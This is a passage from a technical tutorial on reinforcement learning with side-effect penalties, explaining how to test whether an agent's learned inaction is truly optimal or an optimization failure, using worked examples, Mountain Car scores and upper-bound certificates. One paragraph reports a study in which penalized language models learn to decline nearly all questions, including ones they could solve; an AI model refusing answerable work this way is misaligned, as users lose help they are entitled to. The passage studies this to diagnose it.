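| 3 | 10 − 3λ | λ < 3.33 |
| 2 | 10 − 4λ | λ < 2.5 |
| 1 | 10 − 5λ | λ < 2 |

Even if θ₁ drops to zero early on, it recovers, because a fifth of the episodes still begin at step 1 and the slope there turns positive once the agent has learned the later steps. An agent that starts its real task at step 1 therefore works when λ is below 2 and does nothing when λ is above 2. Bhandari and Russo prove a general version of this for tasks with a fixed number of stages. They show that every stationary point is optimal if each stage has its own parameters, episodes can start at every stage, the agent can represent an optimal policy, and a further regularity condition holds.

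When all steps share one θ, starting episodes at different points in the task removes the failure for penalty weights λ between 0.88 and 2. The slope at θ = 0 becomes 2 − λ, so doing nothing is no longer a local optimum when λ is below 2, and the agent learns to work from any initial θ. But an agent trained from θ = 0.5 also learns to work at weights between 2 and about 2.84, where doing nothing would score higher from step 1. Working is still worthwhile in episodes that start near the end of the task, and because θ is shared, the agent also works at step 1.

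Bhandari and Russo use another example to show how sharing a parameter across states can create a suboptimal local optimum. An agent moves between a left and a right state. Staying left costs 1 per period, staying right costs nothing, and switching costs 2. The agent chooses right with the same probability θ in both states. When the discount factor is above 1/2, the best policy is θ = 1, but θ = 0 is a local optimum because an agent that rarely chooses right incurs a cost of 2 when it crosses over and then almost always incurs another 2 by going back.

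They trace the problem to the set of policies the agent can represent. Near θ = 0, the best single change would be to choose left in the left state and right in the right state, but no value of θ does that. The five-step task has the same problem. At λ = 1 and θ = 0.5, the agent would gain by waiting at step 1 and working at step 5, but no single θ can express both. A set of policies can therefore contain the best policy and still have bad local optima. The theorem for policies that do not vary by stage also requires that improving a policy state by state always produces another policy in the set.

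Starting episodes throughout a task usually requires a simulator that can place the agent partway through it. It is also hard to confirm that the starts cover enough, as Stachurski, Yang and Yang (2024) observe in *Dynamic Programming*, because the condition depends on where the unknown best policy goes. They show that a policy with the best possible score from one starting state is optimal from all of them if following it can lead from any state to any other. (Their exact condition, strong irreducibility, is a form of this that also covers continuous states.)

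That result is of little help with an agent that does nothing. It applies to policies that already have the best score, not to the points where gradient training might stop. It also requires the policy to reach every state, which a policy that does nothing rarely does. In the five-step task, waiting ends the episode, so a policy that waits doesn't meet this condition. At λ = 2.2, doing nothing is optimal from step 1, but an agent starting at step 2 would gain 1.2 by finishing.

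### Other ways training can stop at inaction

In the five-step task with a single starting point, inaction is a true local optimum of J, because any small increase in θ lowers J. Training can also stop at inaction when J has no local optimum there. A small change would then raise J, but the algorithm either cannot detect the improvement or responds to it too slowly.

**Random exploration almost never completes the task.** In practice, training estimates the gradient from sampled episodes. An untrained agent that needs 20 correct choices in a row, and makes each with probability 0.5, finishes about once in a million attempts. Until it does, its data contain penalties and no reward. Agarwal and colleagues note that on their chain, gradients estimated from samples would be zero for this reason. Adding a penalty makes the estimate favor doing less. This can produce inaction in Continuous Mountain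 Car, a benchmark in which a weak car is penalized for using its engine and rewarded only at the top of a hill.

Sampling can cause failure even when the true slope is positive. At λ = 0.5 and θ = 0.5, the five-step agent should learn the task. But a batch of 20 episodes has about a 53 percent chance of containing no completed task, and such a batch tends to push θ down. If several of these batches take θ below about 0.41, the true slope also turns negative, and training then leads toward the local optimum at zero. Larger batches or smaller steps make this less likely, but they don't help an agent that starts below 0.41, because even accurate slope estimates push θ down there.

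Adding random actions is often not enough for an agent to find a policy that scores higher than doing nothing. Koren and colleagues note that undirected exploration may need exponential time when the reward is many steps away. They also note that TRPO and PPO, two popular algorithms that limit how far the policy moves in each update, can still end in local optima.

**The agent stops exploring.** Under softmax, the slope for an action also scales with the probability of that action. As an agent becomes nearly certain to do nothing, the slopes for all its other actions approach zero, whether those actions are good or bad. Mei and colleagues illustrate this with a choice among three actions worth 5, 4 and 4. If the agent takes the best action with a tiny probability 2ε and divides the rest almost equally between the other two, the gradient is at most 3ε, even though the agent's expected reward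 is more than half a point below the maximum.

This is a stall, not a local optimum. The agent would recover under exact gradients, but this could take longer than any practical training run. Suppose the five-step agent uses softmax and has reached θ = 0.001 when the designer removes the penalty. Working now improves the score at every θ, but the slope with respect to the softmax parameter is only about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴. So an agent's remaining motionless after the penalty is gone does not show that it was right to stop while the penalty applied.

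**Value estimates are too pessimistic.** Many algorithms learn to estimate the total reward each action will bring and favor the actions with the highest estimates. At λ = 1, a five-step agent that works half the time learns that starting the task brings −1.31 on average. This is accurate for its current behavior, but always working would bring 5. If the agent responds by never starting again, it collects no new data that could raise the estimate. Errors in the estimates can have the same effect. An approximation may apply the low reward from a failed attempt to similar situations where the agent would have succeeded, and some algorithms deliberately use the lower of two estimates to avoid overestimating.

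Training can settle on inaction because the agent's estimates rank waiting above working. This can happen even if working slightly more would raise the true score, so inaction need not be a local optimum of J. If the designer tests the neglected action and it returns much more than the agent estimated, the inaction comes from a bad estimate.

**The agent cannot represent a skilled policy.** A small network, or one that lacks information it needs, may be unable to do the task well under any setting of its parameters. Agarwal and colleagues observe that training over a restricted set of policies can do no better than the best policy in that set. Suppose a network cannot tell certain situations apart, so it can work with a probability of at most 0.8 at each step. Its best ratio of reward to penalty is 1.22, so its critical weight is 1.22 instead of 2.

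At λ = 1.5, doing nothing is the best policy the network can represent, so changing the optimizer, the exploration or the starting states cannot produce a better one. A larger network or better sensors could produce one, because always working would score 2.5. Whether this counts as an optimization failure depends on which policies the designer regards as available, so anyone who claims that inaction is optimal has to say whether they mean among all possible policies or only among those the network can represent.

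## Testing whether some policy that acts scores higher

A designer can prove that an agent's inaction is an optimization failure by finding just one policy that acts and scores higher than doing nothing on the same objective. The policy can come from any source, including a human operator.

*Machine Learning Yearning* (Ng, 2022) describes a general form of this comparison, called the Optimization Verification test. In its example, a learned helicopter controller lands worse than a human pilot, and the designer scores both landings with the reward function used in training. If the pilot's landing scores higher, the problem is in the learning algorithm, which failed to find a landing that earns more reward. Otherwise the problem is in the reward function, which doesn't score the better landing higher. The test works even if the pilot's landing isn't optimal, as long as it is better than the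 controller's.

Ng compares the controller with behavior that people already know to be better. When diagnosing inaction, we can compare it with any policy that acts, even one people wouldn't want. If a policy that breaks the vase scores higher than doing nothing, training has failed, even if nobody wants the vase broken. If a demonstration scores lower than doing nothing, some other policy may still score higher. At λ = 2, for example, the ordinary plan scored lower than doing nothing, but the careful plan scored higher.

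The comparison also assumes that the simulator is accurate. Ng checks this first in *Advice for applying Machine Learning*. If a controller flies well in simulation but not in reality, the simulator is the problem. The simulator is also the problem if an agent works in simulation but stands still on real hardware.

### The procedure

1. Log the task reward and the raw penalty (before multiplying by λ) as separate totals for every episode.
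2. Check that the learner received R − λP after any clipping and normalization.
3. Run the do-nothing policy and the trained agent, and record R and P for each.
4. Run other policies that act, with the same starting states, episode length, penalty and discount factor.
5. Compare the scores. If any policy reliably scores higher than doing nothing, inaction is not optimal.

Separate logs matter because the total reward can rise as the agent stops acting. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, study language models that earn 1 for a correct answer, lose λ for a wrong one and get 0 for declining to answer. They prove that, under certain conditions, training makes such a model decline nearly everything. Its average reward meanwhile climbs from a negative value toward zero, so the curve looks like progress. Within ten training steps, models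 in their experiments stopped answering questions that they could still solve. A model that answered only the questions it was likely enough to get right would have scored above zero.

It also helps to count useful actions. Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, penalized destructive commands by an agent on TerminalBench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. The penalized agent committed 0.66 violations per episode, compared with 3.71 for an agent trained on task success alone. Both agents completed only about a tenth of the tasks, so success rates could not show whether the penalized agent had become passive. But the penalized agent took about 13 productive actions per episode, while the other took about 4.

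### Checking what the learner received

Training code often clips or rescales rewards, so the learner may maximize a different objective from the one the designer wrote. In the five-step task at λ = 0.5, always working scores 7.5. If the code clips the combined reward at each step to between −1 and 1, the last step's reward falls from 9.5 to 1, while the four earlier steps still score −0.5 each. Always working then scores −1. Doing nothing is optimal on this clipped objective, and further training will not change that.

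Normalizing the task reward and the penalty separately, before the subtraction, changes the penalty's weight. If the code divides the task reward by σ_R and the penalty by σ_P, the effective weight is λσ_R/σ_P. Li and Shi normalize the two signals separately so that neither dominates the other.

Some algorithms sample a group of attempts at the same task, subtract the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, and divide by the group's standard deviation. Che and colleagues show that this can remove the effect of the penalty's size. Suppose seven of eight attempts decline to answer and one answers wrongly. The wrong answer's normalized reward is −√7, or about −2.65, whether the penalty λ is 1 or 4.5, because the division cancels λ. A lone correct answer gets +2.65. When answers are this rare, the model therefore learns as if λ were 1. At λ = 0.1, answering is worthwhile whenever the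 chance of being right exceeds 9 percent, but the normalized rewards discourage answering whenever that chance is below 50 percent.

If the task reward never reaches the learner, inaction is optimal, since no policy can score above zero on a penalty alone. Li and Shi call this the inaction trap. When they trained agents without the task reward, task success fell to zero for every random seed. A coding error that drops the task reward would have the same effect. Li and Shi add that the penalty can become the only signal when every attempt in a group fails, because the task reward is then the same for all of them. In that case, a policy that scores higher than inaction may still exist.

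The designer can check this directly by saving the rewards that enter the learner's update for a few episodes and comparing them with R − λP computed from the logs. If they differ by anything other than a constant scale factor, the designer should run the test on both the written objective and the one the learner receives. A policy that outscores doing nothing on the written objective but not on the received one suggests a fault in the reward processing.

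### Which policies to score

The easiest policies to try are earlier versions of the same agent. Training can lose a good policy after finding it, so Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *GEP-PG*, report both the last policies and the best policy from the whole of training, which they test on 100 episodes.

Agents trained without the penalty or at a lower penalty weight are also convenient candidates, because they usually have the same network architecture as the inactive agent. Stanford University's *ML Advice Lecture* recommends a similar check for classifiers, which is to compute the old objective for a differently trained model. If the loss is lower, the problem is optimization. Agents trained at penalty weights just below the one where the agent stops acting are often better candidates, because they have already learned to limit their side effects.

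A short script can be enough when the designer knows roughly how to do the task. A planner, which searches through possible actions in a simulator, can find solutions nobody thought to script. A human can demonstrate the task, but the designer should count every attempt, not just the best one, because J is an average.

Sometimes the designer can calculate the scores without running anything. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) does this for nine published reward functions, comparing a car that stays parked with one that drives halfway to its destination and crashes. Seven of the nine give the crash a higher total. This is a serious flaw in those functions, but it also means that if an agent trained on one of them stayed parked, its training would have failed, because even driving and crashing would score higher.

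Few papers report enough for an outsider to make this comparison. Knox and colleagues closely studied ten papers on autonomous driving, eight of which gave agents extra rewards for behavior that looked helpful. Most of those eight did not compare their agents by total reward, which made it hard to tell whether bad driving came from the reward function or from imperfect training. Only one of the ten fully described its reward function, discount factor, ending conditions and time step.

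### Scoring each policy at every weight

A designer who has trained agents at several weights can score each agent at all of them. This takes no extra runs, because one measurement of R and P gives a policy's score at any λ. Here is an invented sweep in which doing nothing scores 0:

| Agent trained at | R | P | R/P | J at λ = 0 | J at λ = 0.5 | J at λ = 1 | J at λ = 2 | J at λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
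| λ = 0 | 10 | 8 | 1.25 | 10 | 6 | 2 | −6 | −22 |
| λ = 0.5 | 9 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 7.5 | 6 | 3 | −3 |
| λ = 1, 2 or 4 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The ratio R/P in each active agent's row is a lower bound on the critical weight. The agent trained at λ = 0.5 scores higher than doing nothing at every weight below 3, so the critical weight is at least 3. The agents trained at λ = 1 and λ = 2 are therefore optimization failures. A comparison with only the agent trained without the penalty would have shown the failure at λ = 1 but not the one at λ = 2. At λ = 4 neither active agent scores higher than doing nothing, so the designer can't tell whether doing nothing is optimal there without finding a policy that scores higher or proving that none exists.

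The columns also test the active agents. The agent trained at each weight should have the highest score at that weight. If another agent scores higher, the one trained at that weight is not optimal, even if it does the task.

If the do-nothing policy has a nonzero reward or penalty, the bound is ΔR/ΔP, provided ΔP is positive. Every row must also use the same penalty function. Separate runs with AUP may learn different auxiliary values, in which case the designer has to choose one set and apply it to every agent.

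### Continuous Mountain Car

The reward in Continuous Mountain Car has the same form as J, but it penalizes engine use instead of side effects. The Farama Foundation's *Mountain Car Continuous* documents the rules of a widely used version. A car starts at rest near the bottom of a valley, at a random position between −0.6 and −0.4. At each step the agent chooses a force a between −1 and 1. The engine can change the car's velocity by at most 0.0015 per step and the slope can change it by up to 0.0025, so the car has to swing backward to gain speed before it can climb the hill. The agent loses 0.1a² at every step and gains 100 when the car reaches position 0.45. The episode ends then or after 999 steps.

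In the notation used here, R is 100 for a success, P is the sum of the squared actions, and λ is 0.1. Standing still scores 0. A full-throttle run, in which a is always 1 or −1, loses the most per step, 0.1. Even if it succeeds on the last possible step, it loses only 99.9 and scores 0.1, so every successful run scores higher than standing still.

A policy that succeeds only sometimes may not score higher on average than standing still, which scores 0. Suppose a full-throttle policy takes 100 steps when it succeeds, which scores 90, and otherwise runs for all 999 steps, which scores −99.9. It has to succeed in more than about 53 percent of episodes to average above 0.

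Discounting also matters. With a discount factor of 0.99, a full-throttle run that succeeds after T steps scores about

100 × 0.99ᵀ − 10(1 − 0.99ᵀ)

which is positive only if T is at most about 238. The table gives the score for several run lengths, along with the coefficient on the squared action at which the run would break even:

| Steps to reach the goal at full throttle | Score, undiscounted | Break-even coefficient, undiscounted | Score, discount 0.99 | Break-even coefficient, discount 0.99 |
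|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 1 | 30.3 | 0.58 |
| 200 | 80 | 0.5 | 4.7 | 0.15 |
| 300 | 70 | 0.33 | −4.6 | 0.05 |
| 999 | 0.1 | 0.1001 | −10.0 | 0.00004 |

A run of 300 steps therefore beats standing still on the undiscounted objective but not on the discounted one. Knox and colleagues leave out discounting when they score driving tasks because they treat it as an aid to training, not as part of the task. But many learners maximize a discounted score. If a policy beats standing still only without discounting, the agent may have optimized its own objective correctly, and the discount factor may need to change.

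De Froissard de Broissia and Sigaud (2016), in *Actor-critic versus direct policy search*, faced this problem when they compared two learning methods on a version of the task with the same reward and penalty. One method used a discount factor of 0.99, so they applied the same factor to the final reward for the other method. Matching the objectives exactly requires discounting the penalties as well. For a 100-step run, discounting only the final reward gives a return of 26.6, while discounting both gives 30.3.

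Agents can fail at this task because the reward is deceptive until they first reach the goal. Among runs that miss the goal, one that never uses the engine scores highest. De Froissard de Broissia and Sigaud call standing still a "strong local optimum", although both of their methods learned to reach the goal.

Colas and colleagues measured how often this happens with DDPG, a common algorithm for continuous actions. With random noise added to its actions, DDPG reached the goal within 50,000 steps in 22 percent of 1,000 trials. With noise added to the network's parameters instead, it did so in 42 percent. A search that ignored the reward and began with random parameters for the same network first reached the goal after an average of 3,773 steps. The network can therefore represent policies that reach the goal, and the reward was leading DDPG away from them.

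Comparing two publicly documented agents settles one case. Hugging Face's *PPO Agent playing MountainCarContinuous-v0*, a page in an online library of trained models, lists a self-reported mean reward of −1.16, which is worse than standing still. A second Hugging Face page with the same title lists the same training settings and a mean reward of 94.57. The second agent has the same kind of policy, so its higher score shows that the first agent's policy is not optimal. Both pages list reward normalization as off and a discount factor of 0.9999. With that discount factor, the goal is still worth about 90 after 999 steps, so discounting does not reverse the result.

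The second agent's score also gives a lower bound on the critical weight. The agent lost about 5.43 per episode to the penalty, so its squared actions added up to about 54.3. Dividing the reward of 100 by 54.3 gives an undiscounted ratio of 1.84. Standing still is therefore not optimal at any penalty weight below 1.84, which is more than 18 times the actual weight of 0.1.

### How the test can go wrong

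If the designer runs too few episodes, a policy can outscore doing nothing by luck. Suppose a policy scores 2 points more than doing nothing on average, and the difference has a standard deviation of 5 across episodes. After 10 episodes, a 95 percent confidence interval for the average difference runs from about −1.6 to 5.6, so the result is inconclusive. After 40 episodes, it runs from about 0.4 to 3.6. Starting both policies from the same states usually reduces the variation in the difference.

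Trying many policies also makes it more likely that one will pass this test by luck. If 20 policies all truly tie with doing nothing, there is about a 40 percent chance that at least one will pass. The designer should therefore run the winner again on new episodes. The designer doesn't need many training seeds, though. Colas and colleagues used 20 seeds per method because they were comparing algorithms, but one trained policy that scores higher is enough to disprove that doing nothing is optimal.

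Rare, large penalties can make these calculations misleading. Suppose a successful drive scores 10, a crash scores −1,000 and staying parked scores 0. Knox and colleagues find the break-even crash rate in such cases by setting the average score of driving equal to the score of staying parked. Here, that rate is about 1 percent. A policy that crashes in 2 percent of drives scores −10.2 on average, but it has a 36 percent chance of completing 50 test drives without a crash. The designer would then see a score of 10 on every drive, with no variation to suggest that the average is uncertain. The designer would need about 300 drives without a crash to be 95 percent confident that the crash rate is below break-even.

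Exploration noise can distort either score. In Continuous Mountain Car, an agent whose policy is to stand still loses about 9 points per episode if independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 is added to its actions. A policy that scores −5 would seem better, even though it scores worse than true inaction. Noise can also make a skilled policy fail, such as by pushing it into a vase. Some published scores include this noise and others don't. Spinning Up, a guide with reference implementations of common algorithms, turns action noise off when testing some of them but takes the scores of others from training episodes. A designer should score the do-nothing policy with actual no-ops and test the other policies as they would run after training. If the training objective includes noise, a policy that beats inaction only without noise may not show that inaction is suboptimal under that objective.

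When the penalty relies on learned estimates, they may be wrong in states that the inactive agent never visited. Because AUP uses absolute differences, random errors produce a positive penalty even for an action that changes nothing, but never for the no-op. This can make doing nothing look better than it is. Errors that hide a real side effect can instead make an active policy wrongly appear to score higher than inaction. The designer can first score every policy with the estimates frozen at the end of training, which tests the objective the agent had by then. The designer can then retrain the estimates on data that includes the active policy's states and score every policy again, which tests the intended penalty. If only the second scoring favors acting, errors in the penalty may explain the inaction.

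Finally, the agent may be unable to represent the winning policy, for example because a human saw things that the agent's sensors miss or a planner used the simulator's hidden state. Training the agent's own network to imitate the winning policy, then scoring the imitation on the penalized objective, can test this. If the imitation also beats doing nothing, the network can represent a better policy and training failed to find it. If it doesn't, the network may be too limited or the imitation may have been poor.

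## Establishing that no policy scores higher than doing nothing

A single policy that scores higher than doing nothing proves that inaction is not optimal, but a search that finds no such policy proves little, because it may have missed one. *Lookahead-Bounded Q-Learning* (2020) describes the same asymmetry in terms of bounds. Any policy's score is a lower bound on the best possible score, while an upper bound is harder to compute. To prove that inaction is optimal, a designer needs an upper bound equal to the do-nothing score.

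Good learning methods often miss the best policy. *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) worked out the full structure of 155 deterministic environments from Atari games, Procgen levels and gridworlds, which gave the best possible score in each. PPO failed to find an optimal policy within 5 million steps in 60 of the 155. The shortfall can be large. *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (2023) lists a version of the Atari game Atlantis where the best possible score is about 7,933, but PPO reached 6,051 and DQN, another common algorithm, reached 3,222.

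### Exact planning

The strongest evidence is an exact solution, which dynamic programming can provide if the designer can list every state. If the best score equals the do-nothing score, inaction is optimal. Some environments that Laidlaw and colleagues enumerated have over 100 million states, although they had to shorten the episodes in some of them.

If the environment is too large to solve directly, the designer can solve a simplified version. The result carries over only if every policy in the real environment has a counterpart that scores at least as high in the simplified one. Ignoring some side effects or giving the agent extra actions meets this condition. Removing actions may break it, as may using a coarse map that closes a narrow route around the vase.

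The designer can also let the planner see things that the agent cannot. If even this planner can't score higher than inaction, the agent can't either. A planner that does score higher doesn't show that the agent could, because the planner may be relying on the extra information. Ouerdane, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Ground-Truth-First Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning via Converse Optimality*, warn that comparing a learner with such a planner mixes up learning errors and missing information.

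### The upper-bound test

A designer can prove an upper bound without trusting the program that found it. Let U be a function that assigns a number to every state. Write r and p for the task reward and the penalty of a single step, γ for the discount factor, and E[U(s′)] for the average value of U in the next state. Suppose that

U(s) ≥ r − λp + γE[U(s′)]

for every state s and every action. Then no policy that starts in s can score more than U(s). Whatever the agent does first, its immediate score plus the discounted U of the next state averages at most U(s). The same holds at the next state, so the agent's total can never exceed the value of U it started with.

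In the five-step task at λ = 2.5, the following U meets the condition. There is no discounting, and U is 0 after the episode ends.

| Steps remaining | U | Right-hand side if the agent works | Right-hand side if it waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5 | 10 − 2.5 + 0 = 7.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | −2.5 + 7.5 = 5 | 0 |
| 3 | 2.5 | −2.5 + 5 = 2.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | −2.5 + 2.5 = 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | −2.5 + 0 = −2.5 | 0 |

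With all five steps remaining, U is 0, so no policy scores more than 0 from the start, and doing nothing is optimal. These ten comparisons cover every policy, including those that act randomly or depend on past steps. They also cover every larger penalty weight, because raising λ can only lower the right-hand side.

The designer has to check states that an inactive agent never visits. Setting U to 0 everywhere would satisfy the condition at the first step but violate it at the last, where working is worth 7.5. If the designer checks only the states in the inactive agent's own data, the test can't establish that no policy scores higher than doing nothing.

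*Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) states that the best achievable score from each state is the smallest function that meets this condition, and that a linear program can find it. So if inaction is optimal, a suitable U exists. The designer can also treat λ as an unknown and use the linear program to find the smallest weight at which some valid U equals the do-nothing score at the start. In the five-step task, this gives 2, the critical weight.

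The test can also cover a limited network, such as the one that can choose to work with a probability of at most 0.8 at each step. At λ = 1.5, with the same limit on the available actions, U is 6.8, 4.24, 2.19, 0.55 and 0 for one to five steps remaining, respectively. This proves that no policy the network can represent scores above 0.

Without discounting, the test also requires that the episode be certain to end. If an agent can wait forever in one state without penalty, the condition for waiting is just U(s) ≥ U(s), which holds even for U = −100, although waiting scores 0. *Computational Approaches for Stochastic Shortest Path on Succinct MDPs* (2018) applies the test to undiscounted tasks with too many states to list, using functions that are linear in the task's variables. It requires U to be bounded where the task ends and to change by a limited amount at each step.

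Rounding errors can invalidate a bound. In *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs*, Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025) found that ordinary floating-point arithmetic usually breaks the conditions such a bound must satisfy. They store the bound as exact fractions and check it with a separate, formally verified program. Exact solvers produce these bounds with almost no extra work, and checking them helped the team find bugs in its own solver. Their method assumes that rewards are never negative, but r − λp often is negative. If all episodes have the same length, the designer can make the rewards non-negative by adding a large enough constant to the score of every step, which raises every policy's total by the same amount.

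A function that narrowly fails the test can still give a useful bound. If the right-hand side never exceeds U(s) by more than ε, every policy scores at most U(s) + ε/(1 − γ). With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the bound rises by 1. *Boosting Soft Q-Learning by Bounding* (Adamczyk, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2024) similarly turns any value estimate into upper and lower bounds on the best value, for a method that also scores how random the agent's actions are. For a neural network, the largest violation over all states is hard to find. Ouerdane and colleagues check some of their conditions numerically on a stated set of states and record the tolerance, so that others can repeat the check. The result is evidence rather than proof unless that set includes every state.

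### Bounds from simulation and data

The designer can also get an upper bound by giving the agent perfect foresight. The designer fixes all the random events of an episode in advance, computes the best sequence of actions for those events, and averages the resulting scores over many episodes. *Monte Carlo Tree Search with Sampled Information Relaxation Dual Bounds* (2017) explains that no policy without foresight can average a higher score, and reports that the simple version of this method can work well.

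The score of an agent with foresight is an upper bound on what any policy can score, but it can be too loose to show that doing nothing is optimal. Suppose that opening a door has a penalty of 2 at λ = 1, and that the room behind it holds a reward of 3 half the time. Opening the door scores −0.5 on average and doing nothing scores 0, so doing nothing is optimal. An agent with foresight opens the door only when the reward is there and averages 0.5. Because this bound is above 0, it doesn't rule out a policy that scores higher than doing nothing.

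The remedy is to adjust the agent's score to offset the advantage of foresight. If the agent opens the door, its score falls by 1.5 when the reward is there and rises by 1.5 when it isn't. For an agent without foresight, these adjustments cancel on average. Opening the door now scores −0.5 in both cases, so even an agent with foresight leaves it shut, and the bound falls to 0. In practice, the designer computes the adjustment from an estimate of the best achievable scores. *Weakly Coupled Dynamic Program* (2014) proves that the bound is exact if the estimate is, and that under suitable conditions this method can tighten a valid but loose upper bound.

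The designer checks only a sample of episodes, so the result holds only at a given confidence level. Suppose doing nothing scores 0 and foresight does not help in any of 1,000 sampled episodes. Then, with 95 percent confidence, foresight helps in at most 0.3 percent of all episodes. If no episode can score more than 10, then at the same confidence no policy can average more than 0.03.

Some learning algorithms produce bounds of this type as they train. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2026) describes policy certificates, which use the data collected so far to bound how far a policy is from optimal. Guaranteeing a small gap takes a lot of data. By the rate Steier gives for finite environments, guaranteeing a policy within 1 point of the best in a task with 1,000 states, 4 actions, 20 steps and rewards of up to 1 per step would take roughly 32 million episodes, ignoring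 constants and logarithmic factors.

The gradient also limits how much higher any policy could score, but only if training episodes start in enough different states. Agarwal and colleagues show that the gap to the best score is at most the largest improvement the gradient predicts, times a factor that depends on the starting states. With 1,000 equally likely starting states and γ = 0.99, that factor can be as large as 100,000. A predicted improvement of 0.00001 would then show only that no policy scores more than 1 point higher.

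### Bracketing the critical weight

A crude bound may be enough to settle whether any policy scores higher than doing nothing if the actual penalty weight is far from the critical one. Suppose doing nothing scores 0. No policy's ratio of expected reward to expected penalty can exceed the highest possible task reward divided by the smallest penalty in any run that earns a reward. A policy's expected reward is at most the highest reward times its chance of earning any, and its expected penalty is at least that smallest penalty times the same chance.

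In the four-plan example, the highest reward is 10 and the smallest penalty of any run that earns reward is 2, so the critical weight is at most 5. A designer may know these two limits from the layout of the task without knowing the careful plan. If the designer has found only the ordinary plan, which has a reward of 10 and a penalty of 6, the critical weight is at least 1.67, so it lies between 1.67 and 5. The designer then knows that doing nothing is not optimal at λ = 1.5 and is optimal at λ = 6, but can't tell whether it is optimal at λ = 4.

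The designer can narrow the gap by finding a policy with a higher ratio, which raises the lower limit. The careful plan would raise it to 3. The upper limit is too high because it combines the reward of one plan with the penalty of another, and the designer can lower it by sorting the rewarded runs into groups. If every run that earns more than 6 has a penalty of at least 6, its ratio is at most 1.67. The other rewarded runs earn at most 6 and have a penalty of at least 2, so their ratio is at most 3. A policy that mixes the two kinds of run cannot have a higher ratio than the better kind, so the critical weight is at most 3, which matches the raised lower limit.

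The same reasoning suggests a U for larger tasks. In each state, U is the most reward the agent could still earn minus λ times the least penalty it would have to incur to earn any of it, or 0 if the result is negative. This gives the values in the table above for the five-step task. In other tasks, the designer should check that U passes the test. If U passes at some λ and equals 0 in the starting state, the critical weight is no higher than that λ.

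Closing the gap isn't always necessary, because a designer only needs to know which side of it the actual weight is on. A designer with λ = 4 could stop as soon as the upper limit dropped to 4.

### What failed searches are worth

Without an upper bound on the score, the evidence that doing nothing is optimal consists of failed attempts to find a better policy. The most common attempt is to repeat training with new random seeds. If none of 20 seeds produces an agent that scores higher than doing nothing, the method could still produce one in up to about 14 percent of runs, at 95 percent confidence. With 100 seeds, that limit drops to about 3 percent.

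These figures describe the training method, not the objective. In the five-step task at λ = 1.5, exact gradient training from θ = 0.5 never finds the better policy, regardless of the number of seeds.

Trying a different algorithm is usually more informative than adding seeds. *On the Limits of Tabular Hardness Metrics for Deep RL* (2025) compares PPO and DQN on small grids. On one version of a 6 × 6 grid, with a compact description of the state as input, PPO scored 0.07 and DQN scored 0.99. On another version of the same grid, with images as input, PPO scored 0.86 and DQN scored 0.11. Someone who ran only one of these algorithms would have reached the wrong conclusion about one of the two versions. But algorithms that all begin by acting at random can fail for the same reason, so their failures are not independent evidence.

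How much extra exploration helps depends on the method. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2017) gives an example in which the expected learning time without planned exploration doubles with each step added to the task. Doubling the training budget then lets the agent learn a task only one step longer. Methods that deliberately seek unfamiliar states can avoid this, so their failure to find a policy that beats doing nothing is stronger evidence that none exists. If they add a bonus for exploring, the designer has to remove it before comparing scores.

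A failed search is also stronger evidence that no policy beats doing nothing if the same search succeeds where a better policy is known to exist. In the bracketing example, the ordinary plan scores 1 at λ = 1.5. If the designer's method still produces an inactive agent at that weight, its failure at λ = 4 is not evidence about the objective. For a more general control, Ouerdane and colleagues choose an optimal policy first and then construct an environment around it, which makes it possible to measure how close a learner comes to the optimum.

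The designer can also start episodes in states that the inactive agent reaches by waiting, for example after patterns in the environment have changed on their own. Stachurski and colleagues show that a policy that is optimal from its starting state is also optimal from the states it later visits. So if acting scores higher than waiting from any state that the inactive agent has a real chance of reaching, inaction was not optimal from the start.

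### Restarts, learning curves and sweeps

The designer can run a stronger test than training from scratch by taking an agent that learned to act at a lower penalty weight and continuing to train it at the weight in question. If the agent keeps acting and scores higher than doing nothing, inaction is not optimal. If it stops acting, the usual explanation for failure, that the agent never learned how to earn the reward, no longer fits, which suggests that inaction is optimal.

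If an agent starts training with a policy that acts and goes back to doing nothing, this does not prove that no policy scores higher, because the starting policy may be the wrong one. Suppose an agent starts with the ordinary plan at λ = 2, where only the careful plan scores higher than doing nothing. If every gradual change toward the careful plan lowers its score at first, the agent will stop acting. The starting policy may also not be good enough. In the five-step task at λ = 1.5, an agent that starts at θ = 0.6 goes back to doing nothing, while one that starts at θ = 0.7 learns to work.

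Restarting training can itself damage a policy, for instance if the value estimates begin from scratch or the first updates are too large. The designer can check this by restarting the same agent at its original penalty weight. If the agent still stops acting, the restart is the cause.

Learning curves often rise and then collapse, but their shape alone doesn't show whether doing nothing is optimal. If the penalized score J, computed at the final weight, was ever higher than the do-nothing score, the policy saved at that point is a candidate for the test in the previous section. If it passes, training has lost a policy better than doing nothing. If only the task reward rose and collapsed, doing nothing could be either a failed optimization or the true optimum. In the five-step task, training from θ = 0.5 raises J steadily toward 0 both at λ = 1.5, starting from −1.14, and at λ = 2.5, starting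 from −2.11. The two curves look alike, even though doing nothing is optimal only at λ = 2.5.

Sweeps are most useful when run in both directions. The designer raises λ while a working agent continues to train, and lowers λ while an inactive agent continues to train. If the agents switch at different weights, then at every weight in between, one agent acts and the other doesn't, and comparing their scores shows which is worse. The switching points may be far from the critical weight. In the five-step task with a shared θ, the working agent keeps acting well past the critical weight and the inactive one never starts. The working agent scores higher at λ = 1.5, and the inactive one scores higher at λ = 3.

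Suppose both agents switch at nearly the same weight, and that weight is close to the highest ratio of reward to penalty the designer has measured. This result fits training having found the optimum each time, but it also fits neither agent having discovered a more careful way to do the task. Sweeps alone, however many the designer runs, therefore cannot show that the highest measured ratio is an upper limit on the critical weight.

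### Choosing a verdict

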